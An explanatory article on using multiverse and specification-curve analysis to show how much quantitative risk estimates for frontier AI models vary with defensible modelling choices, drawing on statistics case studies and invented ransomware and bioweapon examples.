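# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of frontier AI risk estimates

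## Why one AI model can have many risk estimates

A quantitative risk estimate for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a figure for the harm that the model is likely to cause, or help people cause, over a stated period. Analysts have begun to produce these estimates for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of the harms, such as an engineered epidemic, have few or no precedents, so analysts have to base their estimates on assumptions about how the harm would come about rather than on past events. Other competent analysts would make some of those assumptions differently. Multiverse analysis shows how much these differences matter by computing the estimate under every defensible combination of assumptions, and a specification curve plots the results in order of size.

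### The parts of an estimate

Safety engineers commonly divide risk into a scenario (what can happen), the likelihood of that scenario and its consequences, a definition that Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry over to AI. To get a number, an analyst lists the scenarios and estimates three things for each: how often someone sets it in motion, how probable it is that it then runs through to harm, and how much harm follows. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from a pathway *j* as

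E[H*ⱼ*] = N*ⱼ* × P*ⱼ* × h*ⱼ*

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from one success. Adding up the pathways gives the total. To isolate the part that AI contributes, they compute each pathway twice, with AI and without it, and add up the differences. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, that 2% succeed and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $1.5 million, and the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to a stated baseline, is $500,000 a year.

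"Expected" here means an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A certain loss of $1 billion every year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected value. Because the average doesn't distinguish between these cases, some analysts prefer to describe catastrophic risk by the probability that damage exceeds a stated amount.

The research organisation SaferAI has published a detailed attempt at such estimates, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine scenarios, which run from phishing by amateurs through ransomware attacks on small and large firms to espionage by the most capable states. Every scenario has the same four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An attacker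 has to get through a series of steps, such as entering the network, moving across it and encrypting the files, so the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the chance of success. Human experts supplied the values and their ranges of uncertainty for one scenario, and simulated experts supplied them for the others. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of expected annual losses in dollars. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and say they published them so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

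### Limits and capability thresholds

A risk estimate can be compared with a limit that it must stay under before a developer may build or release the model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends stating this limit as probability times severity per unit of time, for instance less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure, the limit can cap the probability of a scenario described in words.

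Nuclear regulation in the United States has numbers of this kind. NRC (1997), a policy paper of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives one in 10,000 per reactor-year as the value for core damage, an accident that damages the reactor's fuel. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this value would have one such accident a century on average. The value is a subsidiary objective, beneath goals for public health, and another NRC paper reserves the safety goals for generic use and rules them out as a basis for specific licensing decisions. The Commission's staff also did not attach any quantitative statement of confidence when they applied the goals. So even in an industry with decades of practice, setting a number did not settle how sure anyone had to be of meeting it.

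One reason to set a limit on AI risk is that numbers allow people to compare AI with better-studied hazards and to enforce a threshold, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They add that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damages can be proved wrong, unlike a forecast of a "significant" rise. Another reason is accountability. A developer that states no tolerance for risk still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that outsiders have trouble scrutinising an implicit tolerance. With an explicit one, they can see when a company relaxes its standards.

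Most developers instead rely on capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, defines these thresholds as specific abilities that may pose unacceptable risk unless mitigated, and distinguishes them from risk thresholds, which quantify the risk itself. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access, it could discover previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. That conclusion called for stronger safeguards but didn't require an estimate of how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

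The risk from an AI model depends on more than its capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as proxies that often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. The same model does more damage where there are many attackers and poor defences. Some thresholds do refer to harm but do not quantify it. For example, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, requires "additional expected harm at severe scale" without defining "severe". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the same gap in "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give someone making biological weapons.

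Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against practice in other dangerous industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none contained published scores for the probability or severity of the risks it identified. The study assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its February 2026 rewrite. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records a partial exception, one framework with quantitative thresholds for biological and chemical risks. Two American state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, are also partial exceptions because they set a threshold for severity but not for acceptable probability. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, the laws define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than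 $1 billion in damage.

The documents of 2026 mostly continue along these lines. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) again starts by identifying capability levels. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its own framework in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's life, in which the company judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits for the whole industry, which would also apply to capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a scheme that mainly uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation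 of a text. For most developers, then, a numerical limit on estimated risk is still a proposal, and whether it is a good one depends partly on how tightly the evidence constrains the estimate.

### Two analysts with the same evidence

Suppose a regulator set such a limit at $3 million a year for the ransomware damage that a new model adds among small firms in one region. All figures in this example are invented. Two analysts receive the same file, which contains a forecast that criminals with the model will make 1,000 extra attempts a year. One expert puts the chance that an attempt succeeds at 0.1%, and another at 10%. The average loss per successful attack is $100,000 in insurance claims and $200,000 in a survey of victims.

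The first analyst takes the ordinary average of the two experts, 5.05%. She uses the survey because insurance claims leave out costs that policies do not cover. Her estimate is 1,000 × 0.0505 × $200,000, or $10.1 million a year. The second analyst notices that the experts differ by a factor of 100 and that the lower figure barely affects an ordinary average, so he takes the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which is 1%. He trusts the claims over the survey because insurers check them. His estimate is $1 million a year. Both analysts did the arithmetic correctly, and each could defend the result to a critical audience.

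| Chance of success | Loss from insurance claims ($100,000) | Loss from victim survey ($200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (1%) | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Ordinary average (5.05%) | $5.05 million | $10.1 million |

The two disagreements together produce a factor of about ten because the formula multiplies their effects, a factor of about five from one and a factor of two from the other. If the formula multiplied more inputs, smaller disagreements could produce the same gap. Four choices that each shift the result by a factor of 1.8 also combine to a factor of about ten if they all shift it in the same direction.

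Each of the four results in the table comes from one specification, a complete set of modelling choices that yields one risk estimate. All four specifications share an estimand, the exact quantity that the analysts want to know. It specifies the harm, the period, the model or models involved, and what the risk is compared with. Each option in the example is a defensible choice, meaning that a competent analyst could justify it for the stated question before seeing the result. The timing matters because someone who has already seen that the geometric mean brings the total under the limit will find reasons, possibly good ones, for using it.

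The estimand needs the same care, since two figures can also differ because they measure different things. For example, Anterola and colleagues base their calculation on an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion a year in damage worldwide. They compare this with the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024, roughly a thirtieth as much. The smaller figure counts only what victims reported to one American agency. Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, and an analyst who used it for worldwide harm would have a hard time defending the choice. The larger figure also depends on choices about what to count. It includes spending on defence but excludes intellectual property theft and reputational damage, and someone could reasonably decide either matter differently and get another total.

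### Uncertainty within a specification and variation between specifications

Careful analysts put an interval around their estimate, but it usually does not cover disagreements like the one above, though a reader might assume it does. Suppose the first analyst puts a 90% interval of $4 million to $25 million around her estimate of $10.1 million, and the second puts one of $0.4 million to $2.5 million around his estimate of $1 million. Each interval reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the inputs, but takes the analyst's way of combining them as given. The two intervals do not overlap, and the $3 million limit falls between them.

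SaferAI's distributions also depend on a single specification. For the scenario with human experts, each expert gave a best guess for every value, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The simulation carried those ranges through to the annual loss, which captures much of the experts' uncertainty. But every draw of the simulation uses the same list of steps, requires the attacker to succeed at all of them, and assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities. Changing one of these assumptions can shift the whole distribution. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues look forward to claims such as 90% confidence that annual damage will exceed $1 billion when a model passes a given benchmark score. That 90% would depend on the specification being right, and would not account for the chance that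 another defensible specification would have put the damage at $100 million.

Statisticians can express this division exactly by giving each specification a weight. The total variance of the estimate is then the weighted average of the variances within the specifications plus the variance of their means. An interval around one estimate reflects only one specification's contribution to the first term and leaves out the second term entirely. New data can reduce the first term without reducing the second. A larger survey of victims would narrow the first analyst's interval, and more insurance claims would narrow the second's, but the analysts would still disagree as much as before about how to average the experts.

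The analyst partly decides where the boundary between the terms falls. Murray and colleagues drew each set of values in their cyber simulation from one expert, with every expert equally likely, so the resulting distribution includes the experts' disagreement. An analyst could treat other choices the same way, by giving each option a probability and sampling from the options in the simulation. But someone has to choose those probabilities, even if they choose to weight every option equally.

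In the invented case, a reader who saw only the $1 million figure would learn that the model passes, but not that it fails under two of the four specifications. A developer who computed all four estimates and published only the lowest would report the same figure as the honest second analyst, and could give exactly the same reasons for it. Real estimates involve many more than two choices. How widely do estimates of a frontier model's risk vary across all defensible specifications? And would publishing that spread expose a number that a developer had chosen because it fell under the limit?

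## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work

The method comes from statistics, where researchers face the problem of the two analysts whenever they turn raw data into a result. They must decide which observations to leave out, how to measure each concept and which other influences to control for. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, notes that these choices are often defensible but seldom rest on strong theory.

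Sometimes researchers also know how each choice affects the result before they choose, and some results are easier to publish than others. Journals in many fields look for statistical significance, which by convention means a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, *Run All the Models!*, the psychologist Julia Rohrer uses coins to show how selection undermines this test. A fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of landing heads ten times in a row, so anyone who sees it happen will suspect a trick. But if someone flips 1,000 fair coins ten times each, there is a 62% chance that at least one will land heads every time. A viewer who is shown only that coin doesn't know about the other 999, and readers of a paper usually don't know what other analyses the researchers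 tried.

The economist Edward Leamer proposed an early remedy in 1983. In his extreme bounds analysis, a researcher estimates an effect with every possible combination of control variables (other influences included in the model) and reports the largest and smallest values. If these are far apart, or on opposite sides of zero, the finding is fragile. *The importance of measurement and how you can draw ridiculous conclusions* (2024) reprints Leamer's advice to look for other forms of evidence, rather than rely on more data, once sampling error is small compared with the error from using a wrong model. McAleer and Pagan objected in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* that his method is arbitrary in a way exactly parallel to the selective reporting it was meant to replace.

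Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015) also varied the control variables, and the variation in the estimate across models became known as the vibration of effects. One later measure of it is the largest estimate divided by the smallest, according to *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

### A multiverse of 120 datasets

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced the name "multiverse analysis" in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They reanalyzed two studies in which Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013) had reported that women's religiosity varied with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. In the first study, with 275 participants, this result had a p-value of 0.012.

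To get from the questionnaires to that number, Durante and her co-authors had to make at least five choices: which days of the cycle to count as fertile, how to predict a woman's next period, whom to call single, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates. Steegen and colleagues listed the reasonable options for each choice. Where possible, they took these from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, so it is hard to dismiss the list as analyses that nobody in the field would run. The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen and colleagues dropped 60 of these as inconsistent because those combinations used one measure of a woman's cycle length to decide whether to exclude her and a different measure to predict her next period.

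They then ran the original test on each of the 120 remaining datasets. Only seven, about 6%, gave a significant result, which is close to the 5% expected by chance if there were no effect. The other p-values were spread up to 1. The second study had 502 participants and one more way to date the next period, which made 210 datasets. For religiosity, 88 of these, or 42%, gave a significant result. For four measures of political attitudes and preferences, the share ranged from 8% to 57%.

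A grid with one cell for each dataset showed where the disagreement came from. For social attitudes, the result depended almost entirely on how researchers classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", an answer that could describe either single women or women in relationships. Counting them as single nearly always produced a significant effect, and counting them as in a relationship nearly always removed it. A reader who saw only the original p-value would not have known this. Steegen and colleagues concluded that researchers should reword the question. Removing the ambiguity would shrink the two multiverses to 40 and 70 datasets.

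Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, would not have revealed this either. It prevents them from choosing an analysis for its result, but readers still see only one of the 120 combinations. Preregistration works well with multiverse analysis, since researchers can preregister the whole list of combinations.

### Listing and plotting the specifications

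Steegen and colleagues only described their results and set no threshold for calling a finding robust. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) list the specifications, plot the results, and test them jointly. According to *Specification Curve Analysis*, a glossary entry from the open-science organisation FORRT, the plot and the test distinguish their method from a multiverse analysis in the narrow sense. In practice the names overlap, and Linde and colleagues use "multiverse analysis" for the whole family of methods.

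A specification belongs on the list if it fits the theory under study, if the researcher expects it to be statistically valid, and if it does not duplicate another. For example, a researcher could transform a variable *x* as log(*x* + 1) or log(*x* + 1.1), but including both would count the same idea twice. In *Specification Curve*, the working paper that preceded the article, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) stress that this step needs expert judgement and that experts will draw up different lists. Critics of the method have since pressed this point. When two researchers disagree, however, their lists help to show why. If the lists are similar but the researchers reported different items from them, publishing both curves removes most of the dispute. If the lists barely overlap, the disagreement is about theory, and more computing will not settle it.

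The main example Simonsohn and colleagues use is a 2014 paper by Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. Four published critiques followed, each proposing a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions behind the original result. One was which storms to include. Jung and colleagues had excluded the two deadliest, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), after running the analysis with both included. The alternatives ranged from keeping every storm to also dropping the three most damaging of the remaining storms. The other decisions were how to measure the femininity of a name (as a rating from 1 to 11, or as simply male or female), which type of regression to use, which control variables to include, and whether the name should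 matter equally in all storms or more in severe ones. Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications.

A specification curve displays such results in two panels. The upper panel shows the estimates from smallest to largest. The lower panel has a row for each option, with a dot below each estimate whose specification used it. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Pennsylvania, explains that a vertical slice through both panels describes one specification. If an option's dots cluster at the left or right end of its row, that option tends to lower or raise the estimate. An option whose dots are spread evenly makes little difference on its own.

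A plot with 1,728 slices would be unreadable, so Simonsohn and colleagues drew only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. The supplement to their 2020 article offers another way to plot large sets, with a line for each option showing how common it is among specifications at each point of the ranking. For example, about half of the specifications with the lowest estimates left out the year of the storm, compared with about a fifth of those near the middle. The specifications with the highest estimates also tended to leave it out. Omitting the year made the results more extreme in both directions, which might not show up in a comparison of averages.

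The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more when a hurricane had a feminine name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the sign that Jung and colleagues predicted, but only 37 were significant. Even with the original selection of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant. Readers could therefore judge the finding without deciding whether the critics were right about the best model.

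### The permutation test

To judge whether 37 significant results is unusual, a researcher needs to know how the count varies when names have no effect. On average, 5% of tests are significant by chance, which would be about 86 of the 1,728 specifications. But that is an average over many possible datasets, and the count in any one dataset can be far from it because the specifications all use the same storms, so their results are correlated. If one very deadly storm happens to have a feminine name, hundreds of specifications may be significant, and if it had a masculine name instead, perhaps none would be.

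A permutation test checks this by removing any link between names and deaths. The researcher randomly shuffles the names among the storms and leaves the rest of the data unchanged, so any remaining association between names and deaths is due to chance. The researcher then runs all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, counts the significant results, and repeats the process with a new shuffle. Simonsohn and colleagues did this 500 times. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least as many specifications were significant as the 37 found in the real data, which gives a joint p-value of 425/500, or 0.85. The real data therefore contained no more evidence of an effect than data with randomly assigned names.

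The procedure makes one assumption, exchangeability, which here means that any storm could have received any name. That is not quite true of the hurricanes, because all those before 1979 had names of one sex. Some specifications account for the change, but the shuffling does not. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, a related technique that repeatedly resamples the data under the assumption of no effect.

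Rohrer and two colleagues tested whether firstborn children differ in personality from their younger siblings, using at least 720 models for each trait. For the tendency to return favours, about 10% of the models gave a significant result, some showing higher scores for firstborns and others for younger siblings. That is twice the 5% one might intuitively expect from chance, but 77 of 500 shuffled datasets produced at least as many significant results. The joint p-value was therefore 0.154, which gives little reason to believe in an effect.

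The second example in the working paper is a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs. They randomly gave some applicants distinctively Black names and varied the quality of the CVs. They concluded that Black applicants received fewer calls from employers and benefited less from a better CV. Simonsohn and colleagues analysed three samples (men, women, and both), measured CV quality in 15 ways, and used two types of regression, for a total of 90 specifications.

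| Claim | Median estimate | Predicted sign | Significant | Joint p-value for the number significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 more deaths | 1,704 of 1,728 | 37 of 1,728 | 0.85 |
| Black names receive fewer calls | 3.1 percentage points fewer | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 | below 0.002 |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less | 79 of 90 | 13 of 90 | 0.162 |

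Discrimination in calls held up in nearly every specification, and shuffling the names almost never produced a comparable curve. The evidence that Black applicants gained less from a better CV was weaker. The median estimate was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03), but the number of significant results was within the range expected by chance.

Agreement among specifications can be weak evidence on its own. All 90 specifications in the experiment found that Black names received fewer calls, but this agreement alone has a joint p-value of only 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues count exact ties as half, so the p-value implies that all 90 specifications also agreed on a direction in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets, where no discrimination could exist. Analyses of the same data tend to be affected by the same chance patterns. The strong evidence for discrimination comes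 from the size of the estimates and the number that were significant.

The joint test also gives some protection against bad specifications. In a simulation for the 2020 supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues used a type of regression whose assumptions did not hold. Each specification alone found a non-existent effect more than 40% of the time. The joint test did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate, because the faulty regression affected the results on the resampled data in the same way.

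### Many analysts with one dataset

A multiverse contains only the choices its analysts think of, so another approach is to have many teams analyze the same data independently. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data paired 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain with every referee they had met in their careers, for a total of 146,028 pairs. Each team chose its own method rather than working with the others on a common one. The teams then commented on one another's methods and could revise their analyses before submitting a final result.

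The teams reported their estimates as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with dark skin. The results ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction and nine found no significant effect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables.

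Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' prior beliefs about the answer, nor their expertise, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work explained why their results differed. So there is little reason to think that hiring better analysts, or discarding the lowest-rated analyses, would have made the results agree more closely. The analysts also had no product to defend, which makes the range a fair picture of how much results can vary through honest choices.

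The study samples the choices that people make, while a multiverse analysis enumerates the choices they could make. A sample shows which analyses experts actually favour, and may contain ideas that a single author would have missed. But 29 analyses can cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and these came from volunteers who answered announcements on Twitter and academic blogs. It is also hard to say why two teams disagree when they differ in several choices at once. In a multiverse, an analyst can compare two specifications that differ in only one choice and attribute the difference in results to it. However, a combination nobody would pick gets the same space on the plot as the most common one.

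### What carries over to a risk model

Enumeration needs little change. The analyst lists each modelling choice and its defensible options, forms all the combinations, and removes the inconsistent ones. Suppose an expert's estimate of the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds already allows for victims who restore their files from backups. A specification that multiplied this estimate by a separate probability for backups would count them twice, so the analyst should remove it, just as the specifications with two different cycle lengths were removed.

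The main practical difference is that some specifications of a risk model need new inputs. In the hurricane study, every specification used the same records, so adding one took only computing time. The same is true of some choices in a risk model, such as how to average the experts' answers. But if the analyst splits an attack into eight steps instead of four, the experts have to estimate the new steps. A full multiverse could therefore take far more of the experts' time than a single estimate. Linde and colleagues, who face a similar problem with computationally demanding models, recommend concentrating on the most important choices and preregistering them, because selecting them gives the analyst another chance to steer the result. They also advise reporting the combinations that fail to compute.

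Plotting also works for risk models, since the method doesn't depend on p-values. Steegen and colleagues used p-values only because the original studies had, and they point out that a multiverse can just as well consist of effect sizes or intervals. In one case study, Linde and colleagues recomputed a published estimate of how trade with China affects a country's news coverage of China. Each of their 144 specifications produced a central estimate and a 95% interval. All the central estimates were positive, but some of the intervals included zero. A risk model that runs a simulation for each specification also produces a central estimate and an interval each time, so the plot can show the uncertainty within each specification as well as the variation between them.

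The invented ransomware example has only four specifications, so its whole specification curve fits in a table with one column per specification.

| | Lowest | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated damage per year** | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $5.05 million | $10.1 million |
| Experts: geometric mean | ● | ● | | |
| Experts: ordinary average | | | ● | ● |
| Losses: insurance claims | ● | | ● | |
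| Losses: victim survey | | ● | | ● |

The permutation test does not carry over to the two analysts' risk estimate, because their inputs include nothing suitable to shuffle. In the hurricane data, the storms could have received different names, and shuffling the names simulates this. The two analysts have a forecast of attempts, two expert opinions and two figures for losses. Swapping the experts' answers leaves both kinds of average unchanged, and swapping a probability with a loss would be meaningless. There is also no hypothesis of zero effect to test, because all four specifications multiply positive numbers and so show a positive risk whatever the evidence. A permutation test can be used when one of the inputs comes from an experiment, such as one that gives an AI model to a random half of the participants and compares how well the two halves perform a task. Shuffling the record of who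 had the model can show whether it helped them, but this tests only that input, not the estimate of total risk.

For a risk model, the equivalent check is whether each estimate falls below a limit. With a limit of $3 million, the verdict depends on how the analyst averages the experts' judgments, since both specifications with the geometric mean pass and both with the ordinary average fail. Taking the loss figures from the victim survey instead of insurance claims doubles the estimate but doesn't change the verdict, so the regulator would do better to work on how to combine the experts' judgments than to commission another survey. With a limit of $1.5 million, the source of the loss figures would matter too, because only the specification with the geometric mean and the insurance claims would pass. An analyst who ranks the choices only by how far they move the estimate may therefore focus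 on the wrong one, because how much a choice matters depends on where the limit is.

Without the permutation test, a faulty specification in a risk model adds a wrong number to the curve, and no resampling can reveal the error. Readers also have no shuffled curve to compare against, so they can't use one to tell when agreement between specifications means little. For example, all four ransomware specifications use the forecast of 1,000 extra attempts. If the true figure were 10,000, every estimate would be ten times as high and would exceed the $3 million limit, but the largest would still be about ten times the smallest, and the pattern of dots would be the same.

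## Fixing the question and deciding which choices are defensible

Before listing any options, the analyst has to write down the quantity that every specification will estimate. The wording of a limit may not specify it. Suppose a regulator rules that "the risk from the model must be below 1 in 10,000", and the analyst knows the yearly chance of an attack with a biological agent that kills at least 1,000 people. In this invented example, the chance is 2.0 in 10,000 without AI, 2.5 with the AI models already released, 2.8 if the developer also releases the new model with working safeguards, and 4.0 if attackers can remove those safeguards. Even with these figures known for certain, "the risk from the model" could mean several different quantities.

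| What "the risk from the model" could mean | Chance in 10,000 | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack of this size in one year, with the new model released | 2.8 | No |
| What the new model adds in one year to the models already released | 0.3 | Yes |
| What all the models together add in one year to a world without AI | 0.8 | Yes |
| What the new model adds over four years | 1.2 | No |
| What the new model adds in one year if attackers remove its safeguards | 1.5 | No |

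Analysts must also choose the harm threshold, since the rule doesn't specify 1,000 deaths, and a threshold of 50 would include more attacks. The word "model" can be read in more than one way too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favours assessing the whole AI system, including the tools and interfaces around the model, because that is what most risk modelling would cover. It also notes that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, so analysts can't rely on the rules to settle such questions.

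A written estimand settles all of these points. One version would be: the probability that an attack with a biological agent kills at least 1,000 people in the twelve months after the developer releases model M, minus the probability of such an attack in the same months if the developer withholds M and all existing models stay available. M includes the tools that the developer supplies with it and any versions that users train further. The safeguards are those in place on the day of release, and attackers sometimes get around them. If A is the attack, the estimand is

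θ = P(A | release) − P(A | no release)

If the limit's wording allows two readings, the analyst should ask whoever set the limit which one they meant. If nobody answers, the analyst should produce a separate set of estimates for each reading.

### One question per curve

All five figures in the table are probabilities, and all come from the same four numbers, which the analyst knows exactly. If the analyst plotted the figures in order of size, the curve would run from 0.3 to 2.8, a factor of about nine, and a reader would probably mistake that spread for a lack of knowledge.

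Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, state the condition that this curve violates. They write Σ* = {σ₁, …, σ*ₖ*} for the set of specifications that the analyst admits, and T*σ*(y) for the result of specification σ given the evidence y. Every specification in Σ* must refer to a common target quantity θ, or at least to comparable quantities. Otherwise the distances between results may reflect changes in the estimand. To see why, suppose that one specification targets θ₁ and another θ₂. The gap between their results is

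T₁ − T₂ = (T₁ − θ₁) − (T₂ − θ₂) + (θ₁ − θ₂)

The first two terms are the errors of the two analyses, which better evidence can shrink. The last term is the difference between the questions. It accounts for the whole gap in the table and would remain even if both analyses were perfect.

"Comparable" should mean more than "in the same units". An analyst can put a four-year probability and a one-year probability on the same curve by converting one into the other, but the conversion assumes something about how the risk changes from year to year, and that assumption belongs on the list of choices. For regressions, *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a "robustness radius" that measures how far the estimands of the robustness checks lie from the main one. The method uses a statistical test on sampled data. An analyst with a few expert judgements can't run such a test and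 has to keep that distance at zero by fixing the question.

Mixing different questions has inflated the spread of results in published studies. In the red-card study, part of the disagreement among the 29 teams was about what to estimate. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman report in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that a reanalysis by Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) showed that the variation shrinks greatly if one keeps only the analyses that plausibly share an estimand. Auspurg later made the same criticism of a political science multiverse by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, which had 3.6 billion combinations. Once she fixed a clear estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a notice about that critique, warns that unjustified models can "vastly overstate uncertainty".

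One good reason to put different estimands side by side, which Rohrer and colleagues accept, is to criticise a study whose authors might plausibly have tried any of them. Someone who wants to show how much room a loosely worded limit gives a developer could therefore publish the table above, as long as readers can see that its rows are answers to different questions.

### Equivalent, better and uncertain options

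Even when all the specifications share an estimand, some may estimate it better than others. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort choices by what the analyst can know about the options in advance:

- The options are equivalent (Type E). They measure the same thing about equally well, so any difference in the results is incidental, and they belong in the same multiverse.
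- The options are not equivalent, and at least one has a better justification (Type N). The worse ones should stay out, or go into a separate analysis if someone has a reason to look at them.
- The ranking is uncertain (Type U). The analyst suspects that the options differ in quality but can't tell which is better, or has no compelling reason to expect either equivalence or a difference. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend examining these options separately, as an exploration.

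They warn that including unjustified options quickly multiplies the number of unjustified specifications. Five choices with two options each make 32 specifications. If one option is better in every choice, only one specification, or 3%, consists entirely of justified options. With three options each, the share falls to 0.4%. The median of such a multiverse is close to meaningless, even though the multiverse looks exhaustive.

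Del Giudice and Gangestad illustrate the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation has a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Crossing 19 ways of measuring inflammation with 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, so a reader would conclude there was no effect. They then examined each choice. Combining several biomarkers measures inflammation better than using one, so they dropped the single markers. They settled most of the control variables by causal reasoning. Two combined measures and three outlier rules remained as equivalent options, which left six specifications.

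The remaining uncertainty was whether depression causes fatigue or fatigue causes depression. The analyst has to control for fatigue if it causes depression, but doing so distorts the estimate if depression causes fatigue. The data fit both assumptions equally well, so each got its own multiverse of six specifications. Under the assumption used to generate the data, all six estimates were between 0.14 and 0.16, short of 0.20 because the biomarkers are imperfect. Under the other, they were between −0.04 and 0.01. The example shows that 12 well-chosen specifications can reveal a disagreement that is hard to see among 1,216, but Del Giudice and Gangestad built it to make their point, so it can't show how often mixing hides a real effect.

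In a risk estimate, a bad option distorts the ends of the curve most. If a reader compares the whole range with a limit, one specification that nobody would defend on its own may lead them to conclude that a model fails. But if experts disagree about which option is best, an analyst who narrows the set to her own favourite removes the disagreement that the multiverse was supposed to reveal.

In an AI risk estimate, changing the baseline usually changes the question, as the table of readings illustrates, so each baseline should have its own curve. The question usually stays the same under different rules for combining the experts' answers. Both analysts of the ransomware file wanted the chance that an attack succeeds, and nothing in the file showed which average was better, so the ranking of the two averages is uncertain. A rule that takes the highest answer would be an exception, because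 it replaces the best estimate of the risk with the worst case that any expert foresees.

Changing the scenario set may or may not change the question. If the estimand covers every kind of attack that kills 1,000 people, two different lists of scenarios are attempts to estimate the same total. An analyst who leaves out attacks on power grids is then claiming that they add little, and if the evidence contradicts this, the shorter list is worse. If one list covers both accidents and deliberate misuse and the other covers only misuse, they answer different questions.

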